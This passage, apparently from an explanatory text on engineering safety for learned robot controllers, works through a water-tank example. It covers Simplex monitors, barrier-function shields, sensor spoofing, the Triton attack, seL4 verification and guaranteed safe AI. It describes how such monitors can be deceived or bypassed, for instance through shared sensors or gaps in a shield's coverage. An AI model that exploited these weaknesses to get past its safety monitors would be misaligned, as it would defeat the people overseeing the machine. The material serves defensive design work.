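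Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, applies similar reasoning to sabotage. Its method, *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering*, starts from the few events that would harm the owner most. Engineers identify the systems each event depends on, work out how an attacker could cause it, and then change the plant so that the attack can no longer cause it. If an overflow at the tank would reach electrical equipment in the basement, the owner might move the equipment upstairs. That would help even if an intruder controlled every computer on the site. But the method protects only against events that somebody thought of, and moving equipment usually costs more than closing a network port.

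### An independent switch on the tank

Cardenas describes eight layers of protection in an industrial plant, from the design of the process to emergency plans for the surrounding community. Three of the middle layers can act when both the controller and the operators have made a mistake. One is a *safety instrumented system*, a separate controller with its own sensors and actuators. It brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, for example by closing a fuel valve when the pressure is too high. The other two are relief devices, which let excess pressure escape, and dikes, which contain a spill.

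The separation also reduces complexity, as Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum point out in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. A small system that does one job is easier to check than a large one that also runs the process.

Suppose the tank's owner installs a float switch at 3.7 m and a second inlet valve that only this switch can close. The second valve is shut 20 seconds after the water reaches the switch. If an intruder fully opens the controller's valve when the level is 3 m, the water rises by 0.003 m per second and would overflow in 333 seconds without the switch. With the switch, the water reaches 3.7 m after 233 seconds, rises another 0.06 m during the delay and stops at 3.76 m. This result doesn't depend on the model's commands, because no command can fill the tank faster than the fully open valve does.

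If *H* is the height of the rim, *v* the fastest possible rise and *τ* the total delay, the latest safe trip point is

*H* − *vτ* = 4 − 0.003 × 20 = 3.94 m.

This assumes that water keeps flowing out. If the outlet is blocked, the level rises by 0.05/10 = 0.005 m per second, and the latest safe trip point falls to 3.90 m. A switch at 3.92 m would pass a test with the outlet open, because the water would stop at 3.98 m, but the tank would overflow if the outlet were blocked.

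So the guarantee depends on the physical model, and an attacker who can block a pipe can make that model wrong. A generous margin helps. The switch at 3.7 m leaves 0.3 m for the delay, which is enough as long as the level rises by less than 0.015 m per second. Reaching that rate would take a net inflow of 0.15 cubic metres a second, three times what the valve can pass. The margin leaves the top 3 cubic metres of the tank unused, and the calculation needs repeating if someone installs a larger inlet pipe.

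Some limits need neither a sensor nor electricity. In a typical relief valve, a spring holds a disc shut until the pressure overcomes it. An overflow pipe just below the tank's rim, wide enough to carry away 0.05 cubic metres a second, would do the same job. The owner could also narrow the inlet so that it passes only 0.025 cubic metres a second. The level would then take 2,000 seconds, more than half an hour, to rise from 3 m to the rim, although refilling an empty tank would also be slower.

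Robots have mechanical limits too, such as fixed stops on a joint or motors too weak to crush a hand. A moving arm's energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so a gearbox that halves the top speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter.

### How the Simplex switch works

A robot that works among people and objects needs limits that change with its surroundings, which usually requires software. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it as a way for factories to try new control software without risking the plant. The usual protection at the time was to run several copies of a program and follow the majority. But the copies share the same errors. Upgrading a minority of them doesn't change the outcome, and once the majority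 are upgraded, a bug in the new version can determine it.

Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. This is a form of *runtime assurance*, in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller before the system leaves a safe set of states.

Sha explains the monitor's job by comparing it with sorting a list. If a fast sorting program might contain errors, a short program can check whether its output is in order and otherwise use a slower, verified program. A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. The monitor therefore checks only whether the backup could still recover after the command. At the tank, where the backup simply shuts the valve, a Simplex switch would repeat these steps:

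1. The monitor reads the level and the command from the learned controller.
2. It predicts the level at the next check if the valve follows the command.
3. If the backup could still prevent an overflow from there, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over and shuts the valve.
5. Once the level is well below the limit, the monitor lets the learned controller resume.

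The gap between the points for taking over and handing back keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses simpler control laws from the older Boeing 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

For most machines, the recoverable states depend on several quantities at once. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a switch for a rotary pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright. The state **x** contains two angles and the speeds at which they change. The monitor combines them into one number,

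*s* = **x**ᵀ*P***x**,

where *P* is a table of weights that the researchers calculated from the pendulum's equations and the backup controller. The number is 0 when the pendulum is balanced. Below 1, the backup should be able to recover. The backup takes over when *s* reaches 1 and returns control to a neural network when *s* falls below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the rod hard enough that the network began to lose its balance, the switch worked as intended.

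The monitor checked the pendulum every 2 milliseconds, and calculating *s* took less than a thousandth of a millisecond. It skipped the prediction in step 2, mainly because time and computing power were limited. In principle, a single bad command could therefore take the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. The researchers never saw this happen, and they had deliberately used a cautious estimate of which states were recoverable, but an attacker would look for such a command.

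The monitor also needs protection from the software it supervises. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the safety functions in two isolated parts of the same computer. Only the safety part could send commands to the motors, so an intruder who took over the network's operating system would still have to go through the monitor.

### Shields and barrier functions

A Simplex switch takes control away from the model altogether, whereas a *shield* checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any forbidden command with a permitted one. The model can then continue its task while the shield steers the machine around an obstacle.

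Many shields use a *control barrier function*, which measures how much safety margin remains. Call it *b*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the machine and its surroundings. It is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The shield permits a command only if

d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*α b*(*x*).

The left side is the rate at which the margin would change under the command. The positive constant *α* sets how fast the machine may use up its margin. If *α* is 0.01 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 1% of its current size each second. As the machine nears the limit, it must slow its approach, and at the limit the margin may not shrink at all. If the inequality always holds, the margin after *t* seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−*αt*), which never reaches zero.

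Among the permitted commands *u*, the shield picks the one closest to the model's own command *u*ₘ:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₘ‖² subject to d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*α b*(*x*).

For the tank, let the margin be *b* = 3.9 − *h*, where *h* is the level. With *α* at 0.01 and an outflow of 0.02, the inequality becomes

*q*_in ≤ 0.02 + 0.1 × (3.9 − *h*).

At 3 m the permitted inflow is 0.11 cubic metres a second, more than the valve can pass, so the shield has no effect. It restricts the valve from 3.6 m upwards, allowing 0.03 at 3.8 m and 0.02 at 3.9 m, where inflow and outflow balance.

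If the outlet is blocked and the shield doesn't detect it, the formula still allows an inflow of 0.02 at 3.9 m. The level keeps rising, and the permitted inflow would reach zero only at 4.1 m, above the rim. The float switch at 3.7 m would have stopped the water at 3.80 m. The shield makes better use of the tank but requires more detailed knowledge of the plant.

### Tests on learned controllers

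*VLSA* (2025) added a barrier-based layer to a VLA and kept the robot's gripper away from obstacles. Two later studies extended the protection to more of the arm. Both used π0.5 without retraining it. π0.5 is the successor to π0, which Lu and colleagues attacked with lasers and sound.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and the hazard in another. A vision-language model names the hazard, a depth camera locates it, and software tracks it in the image. The filter then adjusts every command to keep the robot's ellipsoids away from the hazard's. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, instead divide the space around the robot into small cells and calculate a barrier function from the cells that sensors detect as occupied. Their filter covers the whole arm and anything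 it is holding.

The table shows simulation results without and with each filter.

| Measure | Agarwal, moving hazards | Wilkinson and colleagues, static obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 65.6% → 27.3% | 76.9% → 8.8% |
| Tasks completed | 62.9% → 61.4% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Tasks completed without a collision | 29.4% → 50.4% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Time to calculate a safe command | 2.2 ms (99th percentile) | 8.5 ms (average, including the map) |

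The columns aren't directly comparable because the scenes and the definitions of a collision differ. Agarwal counted a collision whenever the hazard was moved by more than 1 mm. If only recorded contact between robot and hazard counts, collisions fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

Both filters were fast enough for their robots. Agarwal's arm, for example, receives a new command only every 50 milliseconds. Wilkinson and colleagues needed a powerful graphics card, and they used 1 cm cells near the task but 3 cm cells elsewhere, because using 1 cm cells everywhere took 262 milliseconds, too slow for a moving obstacle.

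The filters reduced task success in some cases but not others. On tasks that vary the object to pick up, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the model kept reaching for objects that the filter blocked it from touching. The filter still nearly doubled the share of these tasks completed without a collision, from 20.8% to 38.2%.

On a real arm, Agarwal recorded contact with the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed 11 placements with the shield and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated their shield on a robot that put a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way.

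These are large improvements, but they fall short of industrial safety standards. To meet even the lowest safety level in IEC 61508, a protective function that seldom has to act must fail less than once in every ten times it is needed. Dividing the collision rate with each filter by the rate without it gives rough failure rates of 42% for Agarwal and 11% for Wilkinson and colleagues. The benchmarks deliberately contain more obstacles than most workplaces would, so these rates are a poor guide to how often accidents would happen in a factory. Still, neither filter is ready to be the only protection for a person near a strong robot arm.

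The VLA tests also had no attacker. A barrier function restricts a command regardless of its cause, which should help against a compromised model, but an attacker could exploit what it doesn't cover. Agarwal's shield doesn't cover the elbow or upper arm. If the shield finds no command that satisfies the inequality, it carries out the model's own command, which is the wrong choice if the model is compromised. A backup controller that stops the arm would be safer, and Agarwal suggests adding a safe fallback.

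Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack on a small rover that a neural network drove along a corridor. Near an obstacle, their monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m per second, then to 1 m per second, and finally stopped it. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In the simulated attack, an outsider doubled the network's speed commands, raising their maximum from 1 to 2 m per second. The rover swerved more, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it finished the course without a collision.

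This is encouraging, but the side limits held in a run at 2 m per second, which doesn't show that they would hold at the rover's top speed of about 3 m per second. The researchers had tested the forward limits at top speed, but had kept the side limits smaller to avoid needless stops in the narrow corridor. They did this partly because they assumed the network couldn't command more than 1 m per second, which the attack proved wrong.

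The choice between a switch and a shield depends partly on the machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that shields can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands. A Simplex switch lets the learned controller operate only within the region from which the backup is proven to recover. Jäger and colleagues enlarged this region for a mobile robot by letting the monitor choose among several backups, and report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

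### When the monitor is deceived too

All these monitors need information about the machine's state. If it comes from the sensors the model uses, one false signal can cause both to fail. Engineers call the failure of several redundant parts from one cause a *common-mode failure*. The rover's monitor and network used the same lidar, so an attacker who hid an obstacle from it would have disabled the protection as well. On Agarwal's real robot arm, one depth camera supplied images to both the model and the shield.

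Some filters share more than a sensor with the model they check. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that reads the VLA's attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of an image the model is using. This saves computation, but an attack that draws the model's attention away from an obstacle might also hide the obstacle from the filter. Wilkinson and colleagues use a separate object detector to identify objects the robot may touch and remove them from the obstacle map. If the detector mistook a hand for one of these objects, the hand would lose its protection.

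One reply is to give the monitor different sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that different algorithms or kinds of sensor have fewer failures in common than identical copies do. For example, radio interference can shift the voltage from the tank's pressure gauge without lifting a float. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends comparing readings from different kinds of sensor, and filtering commands just before they reach the motors.

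Another reply is to plan for some false readings. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, consider an attacker who controls so many sensors that the true state is uncertain. They calculate every state consistent with the readings and permit only commands that are safe for all of them. Suppose the tank has two level sensors that read 2.5 and 3.8 m, and an attacker could have falsified at most one. Either level could be real, so the filter limits the inflow as if the water were at 3.8 m. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports tests of this approach on a drone, which stayed out of unsafe areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to systems whose response isn't proportional to their inputs.

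These filters still work only if the attacker controls a limited number of sensors. If both of the tank's sensors falsely read 2.5 m, the filter will not restrict the valve. An attacker who changes the readings slowly may also evade monitors that detect sudden jumps.

### Triton and attacks on the safety system

A safety system that runs software can itself be attacked. In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to reach the safety instrumented system of an industrial plant in the Middle East. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, Triton was the first malware to target such a system directly. The attackers gained remote access to the workstation used to program the plant's Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers and tried to reprogram the controllers.

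Some of the controllers detected a problem, entered their safe state and shut down the process. Dark Reading's *Industrial Safety Systems in the Bullseye* (2018) attributes this to an apparent mistake by the attackers, and the outage led to the malware's discovery. Investigators found no component designed to cause physical damage, so what the attackers planned to do next is uncertain. With control of the safety system, they could have disabled its limits and then driven the process past them. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) confirmed in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile* that the same attackers had broken into a second critical infrastructure facility.

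Triton is strong evidence that attackers can reach a safety system even when it is separate from the controller. Those who would remove entry points offer part of the answer, because a safety system needs few connections and an owner can therefore isolate it more strictly than the rest of the plant. Triconex controllers also have a physical key switch that can block reprogramming. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners to remove the key and store it securely, alert operators with an alarm whenever the switch was in program mode, and keep laptops from other networks off the safety network unless someone had cleaned them first.

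A more complete reply is to leave out the software. The tank's float switch could sit in a circuit that holds the second inlet valve open against a spring. When the float rises, it breaks the circuit and the spring shuts the valve. The spring also shuts the valve if the power fails or someone cuts the wire. The circuit has no program to alter, so an attacker would have to go to the tank and jam the float or the valve.

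Hard-wired protection has drawbacks. A float switch can stick, so somebody has to test it regularly, and changing the limit means moving the switch. Simple hardware can respond only to simple conditions, such as a level, a pressure or a temperature, so it can't recognise a child in front of a delivery robot. A robot in a fenced cell can have a door switch or a light curtain that cuts power to its motors when somebody enters, but this doesn't work for a robot whose job is to move among people. That robot's most detailed limits have to run in software, so it also needs weaker motors and a lower top speed in case the software fails.

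### Shutdowns as an attack

An attacker may also want to trigger the protection. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) studied robots that respond to spoken safety warnings. An attacker could halt them by adding short, ordinary warnings to the audio, without persuading the model to do anything dangerous. Filtering out such words would also stop a worker from halting a robot by voice. Under other defences, robots that no longer stopped outright might still wait, raise false alerts or keep acknowledging the warning.

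Someone who lifts the tank's float can cut off the inflow at any time. If the level is 3 m at that point, the tank will be empty 25 minutes later. That may only be a nuisance if the water is for washing floors, but if it cools a furnace, the shutdown could cause more damage than an overflow. A car on a motorway or a drone in the air can't safely switch off either.

For many machines, though, losing production is better than risking an injury. Where stopping is dangerous, the designer can choose a backup that keeps the machine working at a reduced level, as the Boeing 777's secondary controller keeps the aircraft flying. The tank could have a reserve supply that lasts until a technician arrives. Protection can also act in stages, as with the rover's two speed limits before a full stop.

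Making a shutdown harder to trigger may also prevent it when it is needed. If the tank's second valve closes only when two float switches agree, an attacker can't close it by lifting one float, but can cause an overflow by holding one down. A robot could slow down at a spoken warning and stop completely only when someone presses a wired emergency button. This would limit the harm from false warnings, but a worker whose hand is trapped might not be able to reach the button.

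### Harms that are hard to write as a limit

Sha's painkiller pump can be safe because an overdose is a matter of quantity. Engineers can set a maximum dose per hour and design the pump not to exceed it. They can also set limits on the level in a tank or the distance between a robot arm and a person.

Suppose instead that a hospital robot moves slowly, touches nothing it shouldn't and gently hands a patient a vial of the wrong drug. Every movement would satisfy the barrier functions in the tests above, because the path is the same for the right vial and the wrong one. A barrier function for this harm would need to measure how close the robot is to a medication error, and that requires knowing which drug it holds and who the patient is.

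Researchers are trying to let people state limits in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained filters to follow such instructions, and the filters reduced collisions compared with an unfiltered robot. But collision rates remained high on two tasks when the filter worked from camera images rather than exact positions. A learned filter may also be vulnerable to the same kinds of deceptive input as the model it supervises, so it is a weak replacement for a simple, trusted monitor.

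It is better to change the task so that a simple device can check the step that could cause harm. If a robot delivers drugs in a hospital, a locked cabinet could release only the drug on the patient's prescription, and a scanner outside the model's control could compare the barcodes on the vial and the patient's wristband before a tray opens. The model would still control how the robot moves through the ward, but not which drug it delivers. *From bits to atoms* recommends similar measures for robots that receive instructions from the cloud, including giving them only the permissions they need and checking each command against the agreed task.

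The cabinet and the scanner then need protection too, since a forged prescription or a mislabelled vial would pass the check. The check also works only where the harmful step is known in advance and can be verified with something like a barcode. A hospital has prescriptions and wristbands, but a household robot asked to fetch "my pills" may find three unlabelled boxes in a drawer.

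## The case for proof

A float switch or a Simplex monitor limits harm only if it works as designed. Testing shows that it worked in the cases tried, and an attacker will look for untested ones. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, usually one that a computer can check, that a system meets its specification in every case its assumptions allow.

Such a proof has the form

if the assumptions *A* hold, then the property *P* holds.

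If a proof shows that a system has property *P* under assumptions *A*, an attacker can't break *P* without making *A* false, even with a method that nobody has thought of. The value of the proof therefore depends on how hard it is to make *A* false. This can be very hard for software on a working computer. It is easier when the proof must cover a learned controller, and easier still when it must cover the machine's surroundings.

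### What the seL4 proofs cover

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the computer and keeps the other programs apart. A flaw in it can let an intruder in one program reach all the others. seL4 is a very small kernel that Australian researchers designed so that they could prove it correct. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code and the proof about 480,000. The team needed two person-years to design and write the kernel, eleven more to prove it correct, and another nine to improve their tools. seL4 is nearly as fast as a similar unverified kernel, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message between two programs, compared with 206.

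The central theorem is *functional correctness*, which means the code does only what its specification allows. This rules out whole classes of flaws, including the buffer overflows that many attacks rely on. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes three further theorems, which show that in a correctly configured system no program can gain more access rights than the owner's policy gives it, change data the policy protects, or learn about another program without permission. On one family of processors, the proofs extend to the machine instructions, so they don't depend on the C code being translated correctly.

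The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as its model predicts, so they don't cover the flipped memory bits described earlier. They also don't cover timing channels, which leak information from one program to another through how long operations take. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a presentation on seL4, lists two more gaps that the developers were then working on, unverified start-up code and a simplified model of the processor's caches.

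At the same rate, proving the 28,000 lines of the ProFTPD file server correct would take about 31 person-years. Fisher and colleagues therefore advise engineers to verify only the parts that everything else depends on, and to write new code together with its proof instead of verifying old code.

### How DARPA rebuilt a drone and a helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this advice in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, launched in 2012. The programme's aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies itself but has room for two pilots. A red team of professional testers attacked the vehicles before the work began and again after each phase.

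The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers knew everything about the design, including the source code, but couldn't touch the vehicle. Fisher and colleagues justify excluding physical access by arguing that remote attacks can reach a larger scale.

| Stage | What the engineers changed | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | Six weeks with the vehicles, documents and source code | Serious flaws in every vehicle; control of the quadcopter in flight |
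| Phase 1, quadcopter | New operating system and about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code | Six weeks, documents and source code; wireless attacks only | No break-in |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | seL4 between the critical software and an unverified Linux system with camera software | The same, plus full control of the Linux system | Camera software destroyed; no escape from the Linux system and no effect on flight |
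| Phase 3, helicopter | Verified software that keeps the aircraft inside a set area | Malware from a maintenance insider and in a camera module | The helicopter stayed inside its area |

By the end of the first phase, the engineers had proved that the quadcopter's software was free of memory errors and ignored any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They had also proved that every valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually affect its motors. They did not claim that every message from the operator would reach it, because an attacker can jam the radio.

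The second phase matters more for old equipment, because few owners can replace all of a machine's software. Klein and colleagues describe the four steps Boeing's engineers took to convert the helicopter's mission computer, which handles communication and navigation.

1. They moved the existing software unchanged into a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that ran on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
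2. They split the software into parts, put these into separate compartments and allowed only narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission management to run directly on seL4. The camera and Wi-Fi software stayed in a Linux compartment, which they expected to contain flaws.
4. They assessed the security of the whole from the strength of each part and the separation between them.

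In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls. The malware could not spread to the software that flew the aircraft, whereas at Natanz malware from an infected drive got past the air gap and reached the machinery.

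In 2021 DARPA challenged hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal the quadcopter, and seL4's own website reports that they failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* describes plans to try the method on much larger military drones.

Six weeks without a break-in would be modest evidence on its own, because a better team might break in during the seventh week. Together with the proofs, it is strong evidence that verified separation can hold in a real aircraft. However, nobody proved that the whole helicopter was secure. Klein and colleagues say the step from their theorems about the kernel to the security of the entire system remained informal.

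An intruder in the camera compartment could still send false data to the mission software, which had to check whatever it received. This was a limited problem on the helicopter, because the aircraft could fly without the camera software. The parcel robot's VLA, however, chooses every movement from the camera's images. seL4 could prevent other software from altering those images on their way to the model, but it can't detect a misleading note placed in front of the lens.

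A correct proof can also rest on a wrong assumption. CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), has a correctness proof. Fisher and colleagues report that John Regehr's team found 325 bugs in various C compilers, including CompCert, by feeding them random programs. CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. In the verified part, about six processor-years of testing revealed no errors of the kind found in all the other compilers.

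### Checking a small neural network by hand

The code that runs a neural network is simple, since it mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers that training produced, and nobody wrote a specification for those. Verifiers therefore check only whether the output stays within safe limits for every input in a given range.

Suppose a network with two hidden neurons controls the water tank. From the level *h* it computes

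*n*₁ = max(0, 3.4 − *h*), *n*₂ = max(0, 2.4 − *h*), *q*_in = 0.05 × (*n*₁ − *n*₂).

At 3 m the inflow is 0.02 cubic metres a second, which matches the outflow. The valve is fully open below 2.4 m and shut above 3.4 m.

A verifier can bound the inflow for every level between 2 and 3 m by passing the whole range through the network. The first neuron's output lies between 0.4 and 1.4, and the second's between 0 and 0.4. The inflow is at least 0.05 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0 and at most 0.05 × (1.4 − 0) = 0.07. These bounds are *sound*, meaning that no possible inflow falls outside them. They are also loose, since the true range is 0.02 to 0.05. The upper bound, for example, combines the highest value of *n*₁, which occurs at 2 m, with the lowest value of *n*₂, which occurs only from 2.4 m upwards.

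Splitting the range at 2.4 m helps. Above that level *n*₂ is zero, and the calculation gives exactly 0.02 to 0.05. Below it, the verifier can keep the formulas instead of the numbers and find that *n*₁ − *n*₂ = (3.4 − *h*) − (2.4 − *h*) = 1, so the inflow is exactly 0.05. Practical tools both split ranges and keep formulas. But each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with every neuron and reaches a 91-digit number for 300 neurons.

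### Following the loop through time

An output that is safe at one moment can still leave the tank unsafe an hour later. *Reachability analysis* computes every state the system could be in after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next step.

If the network adjusts the valve every 10 seconds, the next level is

*h*′ = *h* + 10 × (*q*_in − 0.02)/10 = *h* + *q*_in − 0.02.

If the level starts anywhere between 2.9 and 3.1 m, the inflow is between 0.015 and 0.025, and adding the ranges gives a next level between 2.895 and 3.105 m. The range keeps growing. After 28 steps it runs from 2.61 to 3.39 m, and after 51 steps, or eight and a half minutes, it includes an overflow.

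The tank is in no danger, though. Substituting the network's formula for *q*_in gives

*h*′ = *h* + 0.05 × (3.4 − *h*) − 0.02 = 0.95*h* + 0.15,

so the true range after one step is 2.905 to 3.095 m. The simple method had forgotten that a high level always comes with a low inflow. The correct range lies inside the original one, which means that the level can never leave it. One step is then enough to prove safety for an unlimited time, as long as the equation for the tank is right and the sensor reports the true level.

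Proofs like this are attractive because they hold for any length of time, but they require finding a set of states that the system never leaves. That may be impractical for a machine with many joints and a large network, so tools often analyse the system over a fixed time and try to keep the error from growing too fast.

### The size of problem that verifiers can handle

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and used it on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. Tools have since become much faster, but proofs about a whole control loop still involve small networks. The annual ARCH competition compares tools on standard problems. In one, a network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons makes 50 decisions over 5 seconds to control a car's distance from the car ahead.

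Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they leave out the control loop. Another competition, VNN-COMP, has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the tools had to show only that its answer stayed the same under tiny changes to a particular image. OpenVLA, one of the robot models that researchers attacked with lasers and patches, is much larger, with about 7 billion parameters, and must make a long series of decisions to finish a task.

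Leading supporters of formal verification accept this limit. Nora Ammann, who works on guaranteed safe AI, largely agreed in the early 2025 post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the parameters of large models are intractable to reason about. In a comment on the post, AI researcher Steve Omohundro wrote that the methods for bounding simpler networks are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind most VLAs. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed the conflict between thorough verification and a robot's short response times as an open problem.

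It may sometimes be possible to replace the network with a conventional program that can be proved correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described an automated method for extracting such a program from a network trained to add numbers. His team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He called this a toy example. Addition has a short, exact definition, but nobody can write one for sorting whatever parcels arrive.

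### Why a camera is hard to specify

A faster computer would not remove the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour. Fisher and colleagues think seL4 took more effort than CompCert partly because correct behaviour is harder to specify for a kernel than for a compiler. It is even harder to specify for a robot with a camera.

An owner might want to prove that the parcel robot stops whenever the image shows a hand within 20 cm of its gripper. To state this mathematically, somebody has to define the set of all images that show such a hand, whatever the skin colour, glove, lighting or angle. The robot needs a learned model to recognise hands largely because no short formula can define that set.

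Researchers usually prove something simpler, which covers one recorded image and all images in which no pixel differs from it by more than, say, two brightness levels out of 256. This includes faint interference but not a white parcel that moves by one pixel on a dark conveyor belt, because the brightness at its edge may change by 200 levels. Proofs for a million recorded images could therefore fail to cover nearly every image the robot receives next. Certified patch defences allow larger changes within a small area, but they too cover one image at a time.

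In 2021, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues tried a different approach for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They trained a second network to generate camera images from the aircraft's position, heading and a few other numbers, and joined it to the controller. The combined network had so few inputs that they could verify it. The guarantee covers the images that the generator can produce. It would not cover a laser beam or a false sign unless the generator had learned to produce them, so an attacker would try images outside the generator's range first.

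### A model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 to leave the network unverified and check the actions it proposes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed this into a general design with three parts. A *world model* predicts how an action would affect the surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the proposed action meets the specification according to the world model.

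For the tank, the world model could be the equation for the level, with the outflow anywhere between 0 and 0.02 in case something blocks the outlet. The specification could require the level to stay below 3.9 m. Suppose the level is 3 m and an AI system proposes an inflow of 0.03 for 200 seconds. In the worst case nothing flows out and the water rises by 0.6 m to 3.6 m, so the verifier approves. It would refuse the same inflow for 400 seconds, because the water could reach 4.2 m. With the outlet open, the water would reach only 3.4 m, so the guarantee also prevents some harmless actions.

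In Omohundro's version, the AI system must supply a proof with each action, and a small program called a gatekeeper checks it. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one is simple and takes little computation. It then no longer matters how large the network is or whether an attacker has compromised it, because a bad action would lack a valid proof. This approach is close to the monitors in the previous section. It mainly adds a more general model of the surroundings and requires the check itself to rest on proof.

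Ammann stresses that such guarantees don't have to be absolute. A verifier might prove that the chance of a temperature exceeding its limit is at most 1%. It could also check only a few steps ahead and rely on a backup controller, as in a Simplex switch.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. When Ammann wrote, the programme was paying researchers to develop a language for world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty. A supporter in the discussion of her post agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but said that researchers had planned to settle the concepts first and use better AI tools later. HACMS had produced a helicopter that people could attack, while guaranteed safe AI was, in early 2025, a research plan with some of its components in development.

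### The objection that proofs are about models

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that mathematics cannot provide all the guarantees in the plan. A proof applies to symbols and rules, so engineers who want a guarantee about a physical machine must first describe it and its surroundings in symbols. That description will be incomplete.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that certain flaws in the landing software's code would not make it fail. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, and a faulty transistor could still have ended the mission. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions. Roughly half of these missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50%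 to 40%.

He adds that a precise model also needs precise data about the current state of the world, and these data are often the most expensive part. AI may help find proofs, but he sees much less evidence that it can supply the models and data. Even if the proof is valid, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine on the factory floor matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring.

A participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay raised a related problem about specifications. Programmers can prove that their software never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database is far harder, because the proof would need a description of every system the software might affect. Similarly, engineers could prove that a robot's arm never exceeds a certain speed, but not that the arm will never hurt anyone.

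Omohundro proposes to prove something narrower. He told Dickson that he only wanted a DNA synthesis machine that provably refuses every sequence missing from an approved list, which a biosafety board would draw up. Dickson had thought the proposal required a computer to predict whether any given sequence could harm people. Using a list avoids simulating a human body, but safety then depends on the board. The locked cabinet for the hospital robot similarly enforces a prescription without checking whether the doctor chose the right drug.

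### Margins, monitors and what an attacker can change

Ammann agrees that guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model only has to be broad enough to include whatever really happens, not exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees or 49. Likewise, the tank's model doesn't need the exact outflow if it allows for every value from 0 to 0.02.

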